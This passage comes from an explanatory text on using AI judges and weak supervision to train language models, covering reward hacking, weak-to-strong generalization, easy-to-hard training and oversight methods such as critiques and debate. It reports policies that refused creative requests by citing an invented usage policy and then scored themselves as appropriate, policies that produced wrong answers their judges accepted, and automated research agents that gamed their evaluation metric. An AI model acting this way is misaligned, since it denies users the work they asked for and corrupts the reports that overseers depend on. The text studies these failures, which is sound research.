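Liu and colleagues found a stranger failure in open-ended writing. Like Gao and colleagues, they treated one model's judgements as the truth, in this case OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They trained smaller judges to imitate it, then trained policies against those judges. Judges that scored answers without reasoning first led to ordinary overoptimisation, in which the policy's score from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b did not prevent this. Judges that had learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b before scoring produced policies that gpt-oss-120b rated very highly.

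But these models had learned to refuse the request by citing a usage policy they had invented to fit it, then add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. The researchers had already given the judge a rule and formatting safeguards against answers designed to win high scores. The same tactic also worked on GPT-4.1, the usual judge for a popular benchmark. A small Llama model that used it beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons, though a person who had asked for a story would presumably have noticed that the model hadn't written one.

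The smaller judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b was a poor predictor of the policies they would produce. After training, the judges that reasoned agreed with gpt-oss-120b only slightly more than those that didn't, but the policies they produced were completely different.

### Making the judge answer first

An AI judge's verdict can depend heavily on how the developer words its instructions. Zhou gave judges the same 1,920 computer programs with strict and lenient instructions. Llama and Mistral judges rejected too many programs under the strict instructions and accepted far too many wrong programs under the lenient ones.

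When Zhou instructed the small Qwen judge to recompute each answer and reject it if uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers from the trained policy. When he instructed it to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, it accepted 1.2%. The policy's answer was visible to the judge in both cases.

If a judge works out its own answer and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate cannot exceed its own error rate. The Qwen judge solved 93% of the problems when it worked alone, which gives a limit of 7%. Its false acceptance rate was 71.9%, which means it was largely following the answer it was shown when it was supposed to work out its own.

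When the stricter procedure was used as a training reward, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and rewarded that answer only if it matched the judge's own. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy still did not become noticeably more accurate, so rejecting wrong answers was not enough by itself to improve it.

This remedy works only if the judge can do the task itself. On programming problems, Zhou had judges select one of 16 programs and measured how far their approval exceeded the selected programs' pass rate on their tests. When judges wrote their own program first, the excess fell from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but rose from 59 to 64 points for one with 1.7 billion, whose own programs were mostly wrong. The remedy also requires answers that the judge can match exactly against its own, and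 two good replies to the man with the café could have hardly a sentence in common.

### Corrections that judges overlook

People who correct a chatbot in conversation may supply information it lacks. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether AI judges detect the improvement these corrections bring.

Researchers took 500 difficult questions with answers from OpenAI's o3 model and made four faulty versions of each answer. Each version reversed cause and effect, left out a crucial detail, swapped one name for another or inverted a logical condition. The model that inserted the fault also wrote a comment, as a user might, explaining how to fix it. Another model then revised the faulty answer twice, once with the comment and once without. An AI judge that was told about the fault checked whether each revision had repaired it. A second comparison, which didn't mention the fault, assessed which revision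 was better overall.

With the comments, Gemini 3 Flash repaired 95.6% of the faults, compared with 86.3% without them, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B repaired 77.9%, compared with 42.7%. But when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared Gemini 3 Flash's two revisions, it preferred the one made without the comment in 38% of cases and the one made with it in 27%, and rated the rest as ties.

That preference could be reasonable where both revisions had fixed the fault, so the researchers looked at the 205 cases in which only the revision made with the comment had fixed it. The judge preferred that revision in just 54.6% of them. Revisions made without a comment contained more changes of style, and the judge seemed to favour these over repairs to the content.

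Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a model is worse at judging what it can't do. They used pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B, one made with the help of a comment and one without, in which only the first was sound. Gemini 3 Flash chose the sound revision 87.7% of the time for faults it had been able to repair without help, but 72.2% of the time for faults it had repaired only with the comment. The drop may not come entirely from gaps specific to Gemini 3 Flash, since some faults may be harder for any judge to notice. A more capable judge did help, as Gemini 3.1 Pro was right about 81% of the time, compared with 67.6% for Qwen3-8B judging the same pairs of its own revisions.

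The study also used 1,000 corrections from real conversations. When only the revision made with the correction resolved the user's complaint, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred that revision 34% of the time if Gemini 3 Flash had written it and 54% if Qwen3-8B had. These figures are much less reliable than those for the artificial faults, because the automatic check of whether a revision had worked agreed well with human annotators on those faults (0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but poorly on the real corrections (0.24). The study did not train any models on the judges' choices, but doing so could teach a policy to favour polished answers over corrected ones.

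An AI filter classified only 48% of user corrections in real conversations as applicable to everyone who asked the same question. Others reflected personal preferences, as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and only later said it should be vegan. A correction is most useful when it contains a fact or reason that somebody can check.

### What still has to come from outside

An AI model can replace ordinary raters when it can do the task itself and the developers can state clearly what they want. It is probably better than a hurried contractor at finding a faulty line in a long program, though an expert may still be needed if the model could not have written the program. The people affected still have to decide what a good adviser owes the man with the café. The model can apply their decision to a million answers, but its verdicts are not evidence that those people would agree with it.

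Detecting whether the policy has learned to produce wrong answers that its judge accepts also requires outside evidence. A few labels are enough to find a large failure. In Zhou's main experiment, the judge accepted 94% of the trained policy's answers. Someone who checked a random 100 of them against the solutions would have found about 20 correct, and almost certainly fewer than 35. The check has to come after training, because the same judge may have looked adequate on the original policy's answers. It also has to be independent of the judge, which is much harder when nobody has the solutions.

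Many developers therefore keep some human supervision alongside AI feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes recent work on combining many biased AI labels with a smaller number of careful human ones. In a simple version, people and the AI judge would label the same sample. If the judge chose the longer answer 75% of the time and people chose it 55%, the developer could estimate how much more the judge favours length and correct for it in the remaining labels. This would work only for biases that the human labellers did not share.

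## Training a strong model on a weaker judge's labels

Better judges and automatic checks both aim to give the policy more accurate rewards. Another approach is to train on labels that will often be wrong on hard tasks, and rely on the model to be right more often than its labels. This can work because a large language model has already learned a great deal from pretraining, so the labels may only need to indicate which question the developer wants answered. But training rewards the model for matching every label, including the wrong ones, so a capable model might also learn to predict the mistakes.

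The most important case is a model that surpasses its raters on tasks nobody can check. Researchers study this case on tasks whose answers they know, using a small AI model in place of the human rater and a large one in place of the superhuman model.

### Performance gap recovered

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this design at OpenAI. They trained a small model, the weak judge, on correct labels and had it label a fresh set of examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on the judge's labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, and its performance is the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

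PGR = (student − weak judge) / (ceiling − weak judge)

Suppose the judge is right on 60% of questions, the student on 68% and the ceiling model on 80%. The student has closed 8 points of the 20-point gap between the judge and the ceiling model, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.4. The PGR is 0 if the student is no better than its judge, and 1 if the mistakes in the labels did not lower its accuracy.

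PGR doesn't show how large the gap was. The student in the example is still wrong on 32% of questions, though the same model could have been wrong on only 20%. If the gap were 2 points instead of 20, a one-point error in measuring the student's accuracy would change the PGR by 0.5.

### A small judge for GPT-4

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that had learned only to predict text. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. They tested the models on three kinds of task: answering 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and whether a review is favourable; finding the first move in a chess puzzle; and reward modelling, which means predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred.

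| Task | Share of the gap recovered by ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | More than 20% even with very weak judges, and often more than 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Close to 0 with the smallest judges, but more than 40% for some small gaps | Training a series of models of increasing size |
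| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, and almost never more than 20% | Training the student to predict the text of the answers first |

Students outperformed their judges in almost every setting. The result was weakest on reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF, and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They could not explain why students did so much better on language questions. The "correct" labels for reward modelling were people's choices, so even the ceiling model had learned whatever biases those people shared.

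In the chess experiment, the smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest. This worked because students recovered a much larger share of the performance gap when their labeller was close to them in size. On language questions, where the size difference mattered less, the same method helped only a little, and on reward modelling it didn't help at all.

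For reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the answers, without showing it which ones people had preferred. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. But some of the answers came from people or stronger models, so the text may have given the student an unfair advantage.

The study measured how accurately the student reward model predicted people's choices, but did not train a policy against it. A reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how good the resulting policy will be, so even a performance gap recovered (PGR) close to 1 would not show whether the reward model would remain reliable when a policy is trained against it. Burns and colleagues list this among the questions still to test.

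### Copying the judge's mistakes

With unlimited data and training, a student that fits its judge's labels perfectly would have a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues saw their students move in this direction. When the judge was much weaker than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before it had finished one pass through the training examples. Each example was still new to the student, so it was learning the pattern of the judge's errors rather than memorising examples.

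Compared with training to the end, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by 15 points on the language questions and about 5 points on reward modelling. But finding that moment requires correct labels, which a developer would not have on a task nobody can check. On the language questions, stopping when the student best matched the judge's labels on held-out questions captured only about a third of the improvement.

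Another sign of copying is how often the student agrees with its judge. A student that was always right would agree with a 60% accurate judge 60% of the time. Suppose instead that, out of 100 questions, the student corrects 14 of the judge's 40 mistakes but gets wrong 6 questions that the judge got right. It is then right on 68 questions but agrees with the judge on 80, including 26 that both get wrong. Burns and colleagues found this kind of agreement in all three tasks, often noticeably above the judge's accuracy. Larger students repeated fewer of the judge's mistakes than smaller students with the same training.

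To discourage the student from copying the judge, the researchers added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its answer, even when the label contradicts it. Suppose the judge labels a statement false but the student rates it as probably true. Ordinary training pushes the student's probability for "true" towards 0. If the confidence term counted three times as much as the label, the combined loss would be lowest at a probability of 75%, and the student would still answer "true". The student would also keep its mistakes this way, so the method works only if the student is right more often than the judge when they disagree.

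The confidence term raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest judge and the largest student. It did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small. The researchers checked results against the correct answers many times while developing their methods, so they could have ended up with methods that suited those particular tests. To guard against this, they set aside the largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end.

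A further experiment suggests that a student's internal activations contain more information about the right answers than its outputs show. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to the activations, using correct labels. It was 72% accurate on the original model and 78% after the model had trained on the weak judge's labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on the flawed labels therefore made the right answers easier to read from the activations, although a developer would still need some correct labels to read them.

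### Why people may be harder to correct than small models

Burns and colleagues describe two important differences between their experiment and people supervising a superhuman model. Both could make the results look better than they should.

The first difference, imitation saliency, is that a future model may find it much easier to imitate its human raters than these students found it to imitate their judges. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and are good at predicting what people will think and say, but they have had no comparable practice at predicting the mistakes of smaller models. The extreme case is the human simulator from the diamond thought experiment, which reports what a person would believe. Larger students copied fewer of their judges' mistakes, but this may not carry over to human judges, since larger models are also better at predicting people.

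The second difference is pretraining leakage. The student models' pretraining text probably included questions much like the test questions, with good answers. For the largest models, five worked examples in the prompt were often about as effective as further training, so a lot of the relevant knowledge was easy to elicit. Nobody has written down superhuman answers, and knowledge a model has inferred rather than seen in training may be harder to elicit.

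One of the researchers' experiments avoids the second problem. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to label pictures for a newer vision model that had learned from images without any labels. The newer model became much more accurate than AlexNet. This shows that a student can surpass its judge even when its earlier training did not include the answers, but recognising objects in photographs is a very different task from judging a safety analysis.

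### When theory predicts a gain

Suppose a developer's only judge for sorting reviews is a pair of rules that label a review favourable if it contains "incredible" and unfavourable if it contains "horrible". The rules mislabel "an incredible waste of money" and leave most reviews unlabelled. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use these rules to show that the result of training on such labels depends on the student model.

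A student that only counts words can match every label by learning the two rules, but it then repeats their mistakes and has to guess about reviews the rules don't cover. A student that represents the meaning of whole sentences would treat "an incredible waste of money" much like "a horrible waste of money". Suppose ten reviews mean roughly the same thing and the rules label nine of them correctly. A student that gives all ten the same answer matches nine labels if that answer is right and only one if it is wrong, so training pushes it toward the right answer for all ten, including the mislabelled review. The student can also classify reviews that contain neither word, because many of them resemble reviews the rules did label.

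Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan turn this into a bound on the student's error. The bound requires that wrongly labelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours, and that the student usually gives neighbours the same answer. The student then can't fit the judge's mistakes without also getting correctly labelled examples wrong. They also provide a way to check the condition on real data, and find some evidence that it holds in a limited set of experiments.

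This condition is a problem when human raters share systematic errors, such as favouring longer or more agreeable answers, because a student can learn these errors without making any others. However, Burns and colleagues reported early experiments in which their confidence term could help even when errors were easy to imitate.

The training objective also limits the gain. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that

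judge's error − student's error ≤ C × √(disagreement between judge and student)

where C is a constant, and KL divergence measures both the errors and the disagreement. Training on the judge's labels reduces the disagreement, and so reduces the most the student could gain. A penalty on changing the student too much, or stopping before it has fitted the labels fully, keeps some room for improvement.

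Yao and colleagues prove a similar result for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If judge and student differ by 0.01 nats on yes-or-no questions, their average calibration errors can differ by at most 10 percentage points. A student that closely imitates an overconfident judge therefore becomes overconfident too. In tests with small GPT-2 and Pythia models on harmlessness comparisons, students became more accurate as their judges improved.

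Most explanations of weak-to-strong generalisation rely on the student having some advantage over its judge, such as more capacity or early stopping. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that a student can become more accurate than its judge without one. Their judge and student are the same kind of linear model, trained to convergence by the same rule. The only difference is that the student learns from a limited number of fresh examples labelled by the judge. The student learns too little if there are too few examples, and can reproduce the judge, including its noise, if there are too many. With a number in between, it can learn more of the judge's knowledge than of its noise.

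Collecting more weak labels can therefore make a student worse. More comparisons helped in the reward-model experiments by Gao and colleagues, but the labels there were correct by definition. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models in which adding examples labelled by a weaker teacher eventually removed the student's advantage. Their own proofs cover only linear models and random-feature models. In random-feature models, extra labels do no harm if the student's size is the bottleneck.

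### Learning which labels to trust

If some of a judge's labels are more reliable than others, the developer can keep the more reliable ones and discard the rest. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the judge's internal activations whether its answer is correct. The network learned from questions with known answers, then scored the judge's labels on other sets of questions in the same multiple-choice format. The student trained only on the highest-scoring labels, 98% of which were correct.

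The table shows the result for Uzunoğlu and colleagues' largest Qwen model, averaged over five sets of questions on science and everyday knowledge. They use the student's accuracy before training as the baseline for recovery, whereas PGR uses the judge's accuracy. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Recovery from the untrained student | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge (0.6 billion parameters) | 52.6% | | 0 |
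| Student before training (14 billion) | 79.4% | 0% | 0.78 |
| Student trained on randomly chosen weak labels | 86.0% | 87% | 0.97 |
| Student trained on trusted weak labels | 87.1% | 101% | 1.00 |
| Student trained on correct labels | 87.0% | 100% | 1 |

Training on trusted labels worked as well as training on correct ones. But the untrained student already had a PGR of 0.78, because it knew most of the answers. A high PGR can therefore mean that the student had little to learn from the judge, so readers need the untrained student's accuracy to interpret it. Randomly chosen labels also did well here, so the filter could add only about one percentage point of accuracy.

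The filter mattered more in chess. The same student solved 38.1% of puzzles after training on random weak labels, 39.9% after training on correct labels, and 44.1% after training on trusted weak labels. The filter had selected easier puzzles, and when Uzunoğlu and colleagues corrected the few wrong moves in the selection, the student scored 43.6%. The student evidently gained more from the choice of puzzles than from the accuracy of the labels. The method worked less well with OLMo, a different family of models, whose largest student reached 41.5%, compared with 54.5% on correct labels.

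A filter trained on one type of task, such as multiple-choice questions, worked worse on another, such as chess. The developer therefore needs similar tasks with known answers, which may not exist for the hardest judgements. The filter also reads the judge's activations, which it can't do with a human rater. The researchers suggest studying noisy human labels in future work.

### Choosing a judge by what the student inherits

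*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that the most accurate of several weak judges can be the wrong choice for training a student. For a certain class of linear students, the paper divides a judge's error into a part the student can represent and a part it can't. The student inherits the first part and filters out the second.

| | Error the student inherits | Error the student filters out | Judge's total error | Student's error |
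|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 1 | 16 | 17 | 1 |
| Judge B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The figures are invented mean squared errors and assume a student that could represent the truth exactly. Judge A has more than four times the error of judge B, but the student trained on A's labels has only a quarter of the error of the student trained on B's. Judge A might correspond to a human rater who often makes mistakes that follow no pattern, and judge B to a careful rater who consistently favours confident answers.

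The developer can't tell which judge is better from their labels alone. Li and Cai construct two situations in which all the judges give the same labels and all the students learn the same things, but the truth differs, and so the best way to combine the judges differs too. A limited number of correct labels can identify the best combination. However complex the student is, the number of unknown quantities to estimate is at most one less than the number of judges, so five judges would leave at most four.

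These results apply to linear models and squared error, and Li and Cai tested them only on artificial data. In those tests, the correlation between a judge's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the judges' errors had no structure and 0.34 when they had a strong structure. It is unknown whether real language models behave like this, though Li and Cai cite evidence from Goel and colleagues that students gain more from judges whose knowledge complements their own.

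### Nine automated researchers

In 2026, Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better methods of weak supervision (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Their task was to raise PGR with a judge of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. The student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Each agent proposed its own ideas, ran experiments and shared its findings with the others. The agents never received the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server, which returned their PGR.

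Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. Burns and colleagues had got their weakest results on reward modelling, out of three tasks, so this appeared to be a large advance.

One of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, compares the judge's labels with the strong model's own predictions to estimate how often the judge errs on different kinds of comparison. It then calculates the probability that each label is right and trains the student on these probabilities. The trained student's predictions are better than the original model's, so the method repeats the process with them.

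The agents' methods transferred unevenly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 at judging mathematical answers and 0.47 at judging programs. Another leading method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on programs. It relied on the student's own first answers, which were much less accurate for programs.

When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, performance rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues identify it as the one that had scored 0.78. They found that the original model's leanings were too weak to correct many labels. They had tried only one simple way of eliciting those leanings, and suspect that a better one would have helped.

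The 0.97 is probably too high an estimate of how well the method works in general. The agents could submit unlimited attempts, so they chose methods partly for their scores on the test data. They also gamed the metric, and the researchers disqualified the attempts they caught. The transfer tests are better evidence, because the agents had not developed their methods on those tasks. The comparison with people was also uneven, because the two researchers adjusted existing methods while the agents could invent new ones.

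More fundamentally, the server needed the correct labels to calculate PGR. A developer could use agents in this way on tasks with known answers, then apply the winning method to tasks without known answers. But the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 shows that a method can easily fail when the models and data change, and the developer would have no score to detect that failure on a task nobody can check.

### From easy examples to hard ones

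A developer could train only on easy examples, which people can label correctly, instead of using unreliable labels on hard ones. The student then has no mistakes to copy, but it also gets no guidance on the tasks that matter most. Generalisation to those tasks can fail, just as ordinary chat training did not by itself make Claude behave well as an agent. Results have been more encouraging on questions with definite answers.

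Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave models easy examples and tested them on hard questions. In one case the examples came from secondary-school science and the test from university courses. In another, the examples were arithmetic problems with two or three steps, and the test problems had six to eleven. They measured the

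supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

where each term is accuracy on hard questions, after training on easy examples, on hard examples or not at all. If a model scores 60% untrained, 69% after easy examples and 70% after hard ones, the result is 90%. Hase and colleagues chose the untrained model as the starting point because, as in the tests of trust functions, a strong model often does better untrained than a weak model does after training.

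Training on easy examples usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap, across models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and several training methods. In many of the tests, the training consisted of at most ten examples in the prompt. Ten school questions cannot teach a model university physics, so the examples must have drawn out knowledge it already had, which is also how Hase and colleagues explain the result. Easy examples could even work better than hard ones when they were cheaper to collect or had fewer wrong labels. The effect may weaken when the test questions are much harder than the examples.

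Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, applied the idea to reward models. They used competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty, and trained only on solutions to problems from the three easiest levels. A 34-billion-parameter model trained to write solutions did almost as well as one trained on all five levels, scoring 32.2% against 35.4% on a test covering every level.

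The researchers expected the ability to judge solutions to carry over to harder problems better than the ability to write them. A mistake in a single step of algebra looks much the same in a hard problem as in an easy one. They trained a reward model on the easy problems to assess both the individual steps of a solution and its final answer. The solver then wrote many solutions to each test problem, and the researchers chose the final answer by a vote in which each solution's weight depended on its score from the reward model. This raised accuracy to 52.5% with up to 1,024 solutions per problem, compared with 46.0% at best for an ordinary majority vote among 256 solutions from a solver of the same size.

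Sun and colleagues also used the reward model for reinforcement learning on hard problems, without showing the policy any correct answers to them. A 7-billion-parameter policy scored 34.0%, and the method could outperform reinforcement learning that used the correct final answers to problems at all five difficulty levels. The test set also included easy problems, so these scores overstate performance on the hard ones. Mathematics suits the method unusually well because a person or model can check a solution one step at a time. Few people could divide the advice about the café into steps that are each right or wrong.

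A later study, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), found only limited generalisation, both from easy questions to hard ones and from hard to easy. It measured difficulty by how well models do on each question, whereas Hase and colleagues had mainly used human measures such as school grade. This may explain part of the disagreement, since questions that are hard for people aren't always hard for models. A university question, for example, can be easy for a model trained on the textbook. The human measure seems more relevant to supervising models on work that people can't check, but it may overstate how far the model has had to generalise.

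### Labels from the model's own consistency

If a strong model has already learned the answers, a developer might not need a judge. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method called internal coherence maximisation, which searches for a set of labels that support one another. The model first labels every example. The method then removes contradictions by keeping the more probable labels, for example when two different answers to the same mathematical problem are both marked correct.

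Next, the method divides the examples into several parts. It trains the model on all but one part, has it relabel the part left out, and repeats this for each part. A label that doesn't fit the pattern of the rest is likely to change. After several rounds, the labels should be free of contradictions and predictable from one another, and the method trains the model on the final set.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) says that this method and several related ones have matched training on correct labels, and offers an explanation. Many policies would fit a small set of labels, and most of them would do badly on new questions. The theory favours choosing the policy to which the original model assigns the highest probability, which is also the one with the shortest description. A set of answers with a one-in-a-thousand probability takes about 10 bits to describe, and a one-in-a-million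 set takes about 20. The original model is the best guide to which answers are plausible because it has learned from more text than any alternative. The paper treats the search for coherence as a supplement to some correct labels, although the search itself uses none.

Later results suggest that the model's starting knowledge limits this approach. Anthropic's researchers tuned four existing methods by hand, including a form of unsupervised elicitation, and none exceeded a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences. Some of the agents' methods that relied on the strong model's own leanings also failed on programs and in the production trial, where those leanings were poor.

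Consistency also doesn't determine what the labels mean. One of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.93, first searched the student's activations for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. The search could find the direction but not which end was "true", so the method chose the end that agreed with most of the weak judge's labels. Very weak labels are enough for this. If a judge is right 60% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a majority of 100 labels will identify the correct end about 97% of the time. This may partly explain why students can learn so much from poor judges.

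Training on a weaker judge's labels works less well if the model has more than one consistent way to separate the statements, such as by what is true and by what people believe. As with the two reporters in the diamond thought experiment, mistakes in people's labels would favour separating them by what people believe. To get the model to separate them by what is true, a developer needs examples that people usually get wrong but somebody knows the right answer to.

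## Helping people judge work they cannot check alone

Weak supervision relies on the student being right where its labels are wrong. Developers can also try to make the labels more accurate by helping people judge better. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models reliably even after they reach broadly human-level performance. Some researchers also count weak-to-strong training as scalable oversight, but the methods listed in the paper all aim to improve the supervisor's judgement.

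The help usually comes from AI models, but a person still judges the work. A rater checking the advice to the man with the café could ask a model to look for faults in it, read a debate between two models about it, or check the rent, wages and expected sales one at a time.

### Testing help against known answers

To test whether help works, researchers need questions that the raters can't answer alone but somebody else can. Bowman and colleagues used sandwiching, a design Cotra proposed in 2021, in which the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts work with the model on a task without help from the experts, who then mark the result. The eventual aim is a method that non-experts can apply correctly at the first attempt, because no expert could correct them on a task nobody can check.

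The experiment used known answers in place of experts. Participants chatted with a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model while answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from specialist exams. Others came from QuALITY and were about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
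| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, participants closed 55% of the gap to the experts on exam questions and 63% on story questions. They also did better than the model alone, so they were not just copying its answers. On story questions, they learned to ask for a quotation they could look up. On exam questions, they asked the model whether each option was true, clearing the conversation between options to see whether its answers were consistent.

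However, participants' average confidence on exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, more than their accuracy did. They sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible. When their combined vote on these questions had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

The results come from just four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group who already outperformed the model without help. The design requires non-experts, but this also removed the people the model was least likely to help. The researchers revealed the right answer after every question, which would be impossible on a task nobody can check.

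### Critiques

A critique describes a specific fault in an output, and the rater decides whether the fault is real. The method assumes that this decision is easier than finding the fault, as it often is with a bug in a program.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models both to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the setting is a video game, and the revised summary placed the kingdom in Minecraft.

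Raters who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more faults than raters without them. In summaries that people had written to mislead, assisted raters found the planted fault 50% more often. The number of model critiques that assisted raters used was about equal to the number of faults that unassisted raters found, which implies that assisted raters found only about half as many faults on their own as unassisted raters did, either because the model had already listed the obvious ones or because they searched less.

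Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they were also better critics, and on most tasks they were better at criticising their own work. Models were better at detecting that an answer was flawed than at explaining the flaw, and the researchers found no clear sign that this gap narrowed as models grew. Even large models may therefore detect flaws that they don't describe to a rater.

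Critiques can lead raters to reject good work, and the number of faults found does not measure how often this happens. Saunders and colleagues' models would critique even a perfect answer when asked, so the researchers also trained them to estimate whether an answer had any faults. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested model critics on computer code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites both studies as evidence that critiques help people find flaws, but warns that critics can invent problems.

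Suppose 5% of 10,000 outputs are flawed. Suppose also that critiques help raters catch 70% of the flawed outputs instead of 40%, but lead them to wrongly flag 25% of the sound ones instead of 10%.

| | Unaided | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs flagged, out of 500 | 200 | 350 |
| Sound outputs flagged, out of 9,500 | 950 | 2,375 |
| All outputs flagged | 1,150 | 2,725 |
| Share of flagged outputs that are flawed | 17% | 13% |

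Raters catch 150 more flaws, but a smaller share of the cases they flag contain one. A team that investigates every flag would have 1,575 more cases to check, and only about one in ten of those would contain a flaw. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed flaw would do.

Critiques affect training differently. Without help, raters approve 90% of sound outputs and 60% of flawed ones, a difference of 30 points. With critiques, they approve 75% and 30%, a difference of 45 points. A policy therefore gains 50% more approval from turning a flawed output into a sound one, despite the extra false alarms. This holds only if the false alarms have no pattern that the policy can learn. If critics tend to object to unusual but correct solutions, training would teach the policy to avoid such solutions.

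### Debate

A rater who can't check an answer may be unable to check a critique of it either. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two equally capable models argue for opposing answers while a judge picks the winner. Training rewards the models for winning, which gives each an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The method depends on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, as restated in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

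In the ideal case, a debate narrows a large question to a small one. Suppose two models disagree about the sum of 1,048,576 numbers. Each model gives a total for each half of the list. Since their overall sums differ, they must disagree about at least one half, so they split that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) describes a theorem that a judge with limited time can correctly decide any question in PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power. PSPACE is a class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though possibly in an enormous number of steps. The paper adds that the judge needs to inspect very little of the debate.

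Such proofs do not cover every way a human judge can fail. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that they treat the verifier as an efficient algorithm that needs only a few human judgements, but a person may carry out a check incorrectly. A dishonest debater could also make an argument so complicated that neither the judge nor the honest debater can find the mistake. Theorists have proposed versions of debate meant to reduce this risk.

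### Hidden stories and visible problems

Many experiments on debate have used QuALITY stories that the judge can't see. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael, explains the design. Two debaters who have read the story argue for different answers and can show the judge quotations that are certified as genuine. In the usual comparison, called consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. This stands in for ordinary RLHF, where the rater hears only from the model being judged. A judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time in both setups.

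In several experiments, judges were more accurate with two debaters than with one adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that many of the human judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Khan, Hughes and others found in 2024 that debates between strong models helped weaker judges, and that judges did better when the researchers selected for more persuasive debaters.

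The advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story, so Elasky and colleagues think part of the benefit may come from finding evidence rather than reasoning about it. In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and others tested debate on mathematics, programming, logic and images, where the judge could see the whole problem. Carro and colleagues report that debate without hidden information did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

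Consultancy is also easy to beat, because it makes a model argue for an answer it might not have chosen itself. Elasky and colleagues let one model propose its own solution and another agree or disagree with it. A weaker AI model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, they gave the same judge only the proposer's solution and defence. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and the judge had all the task information except the correct answer.

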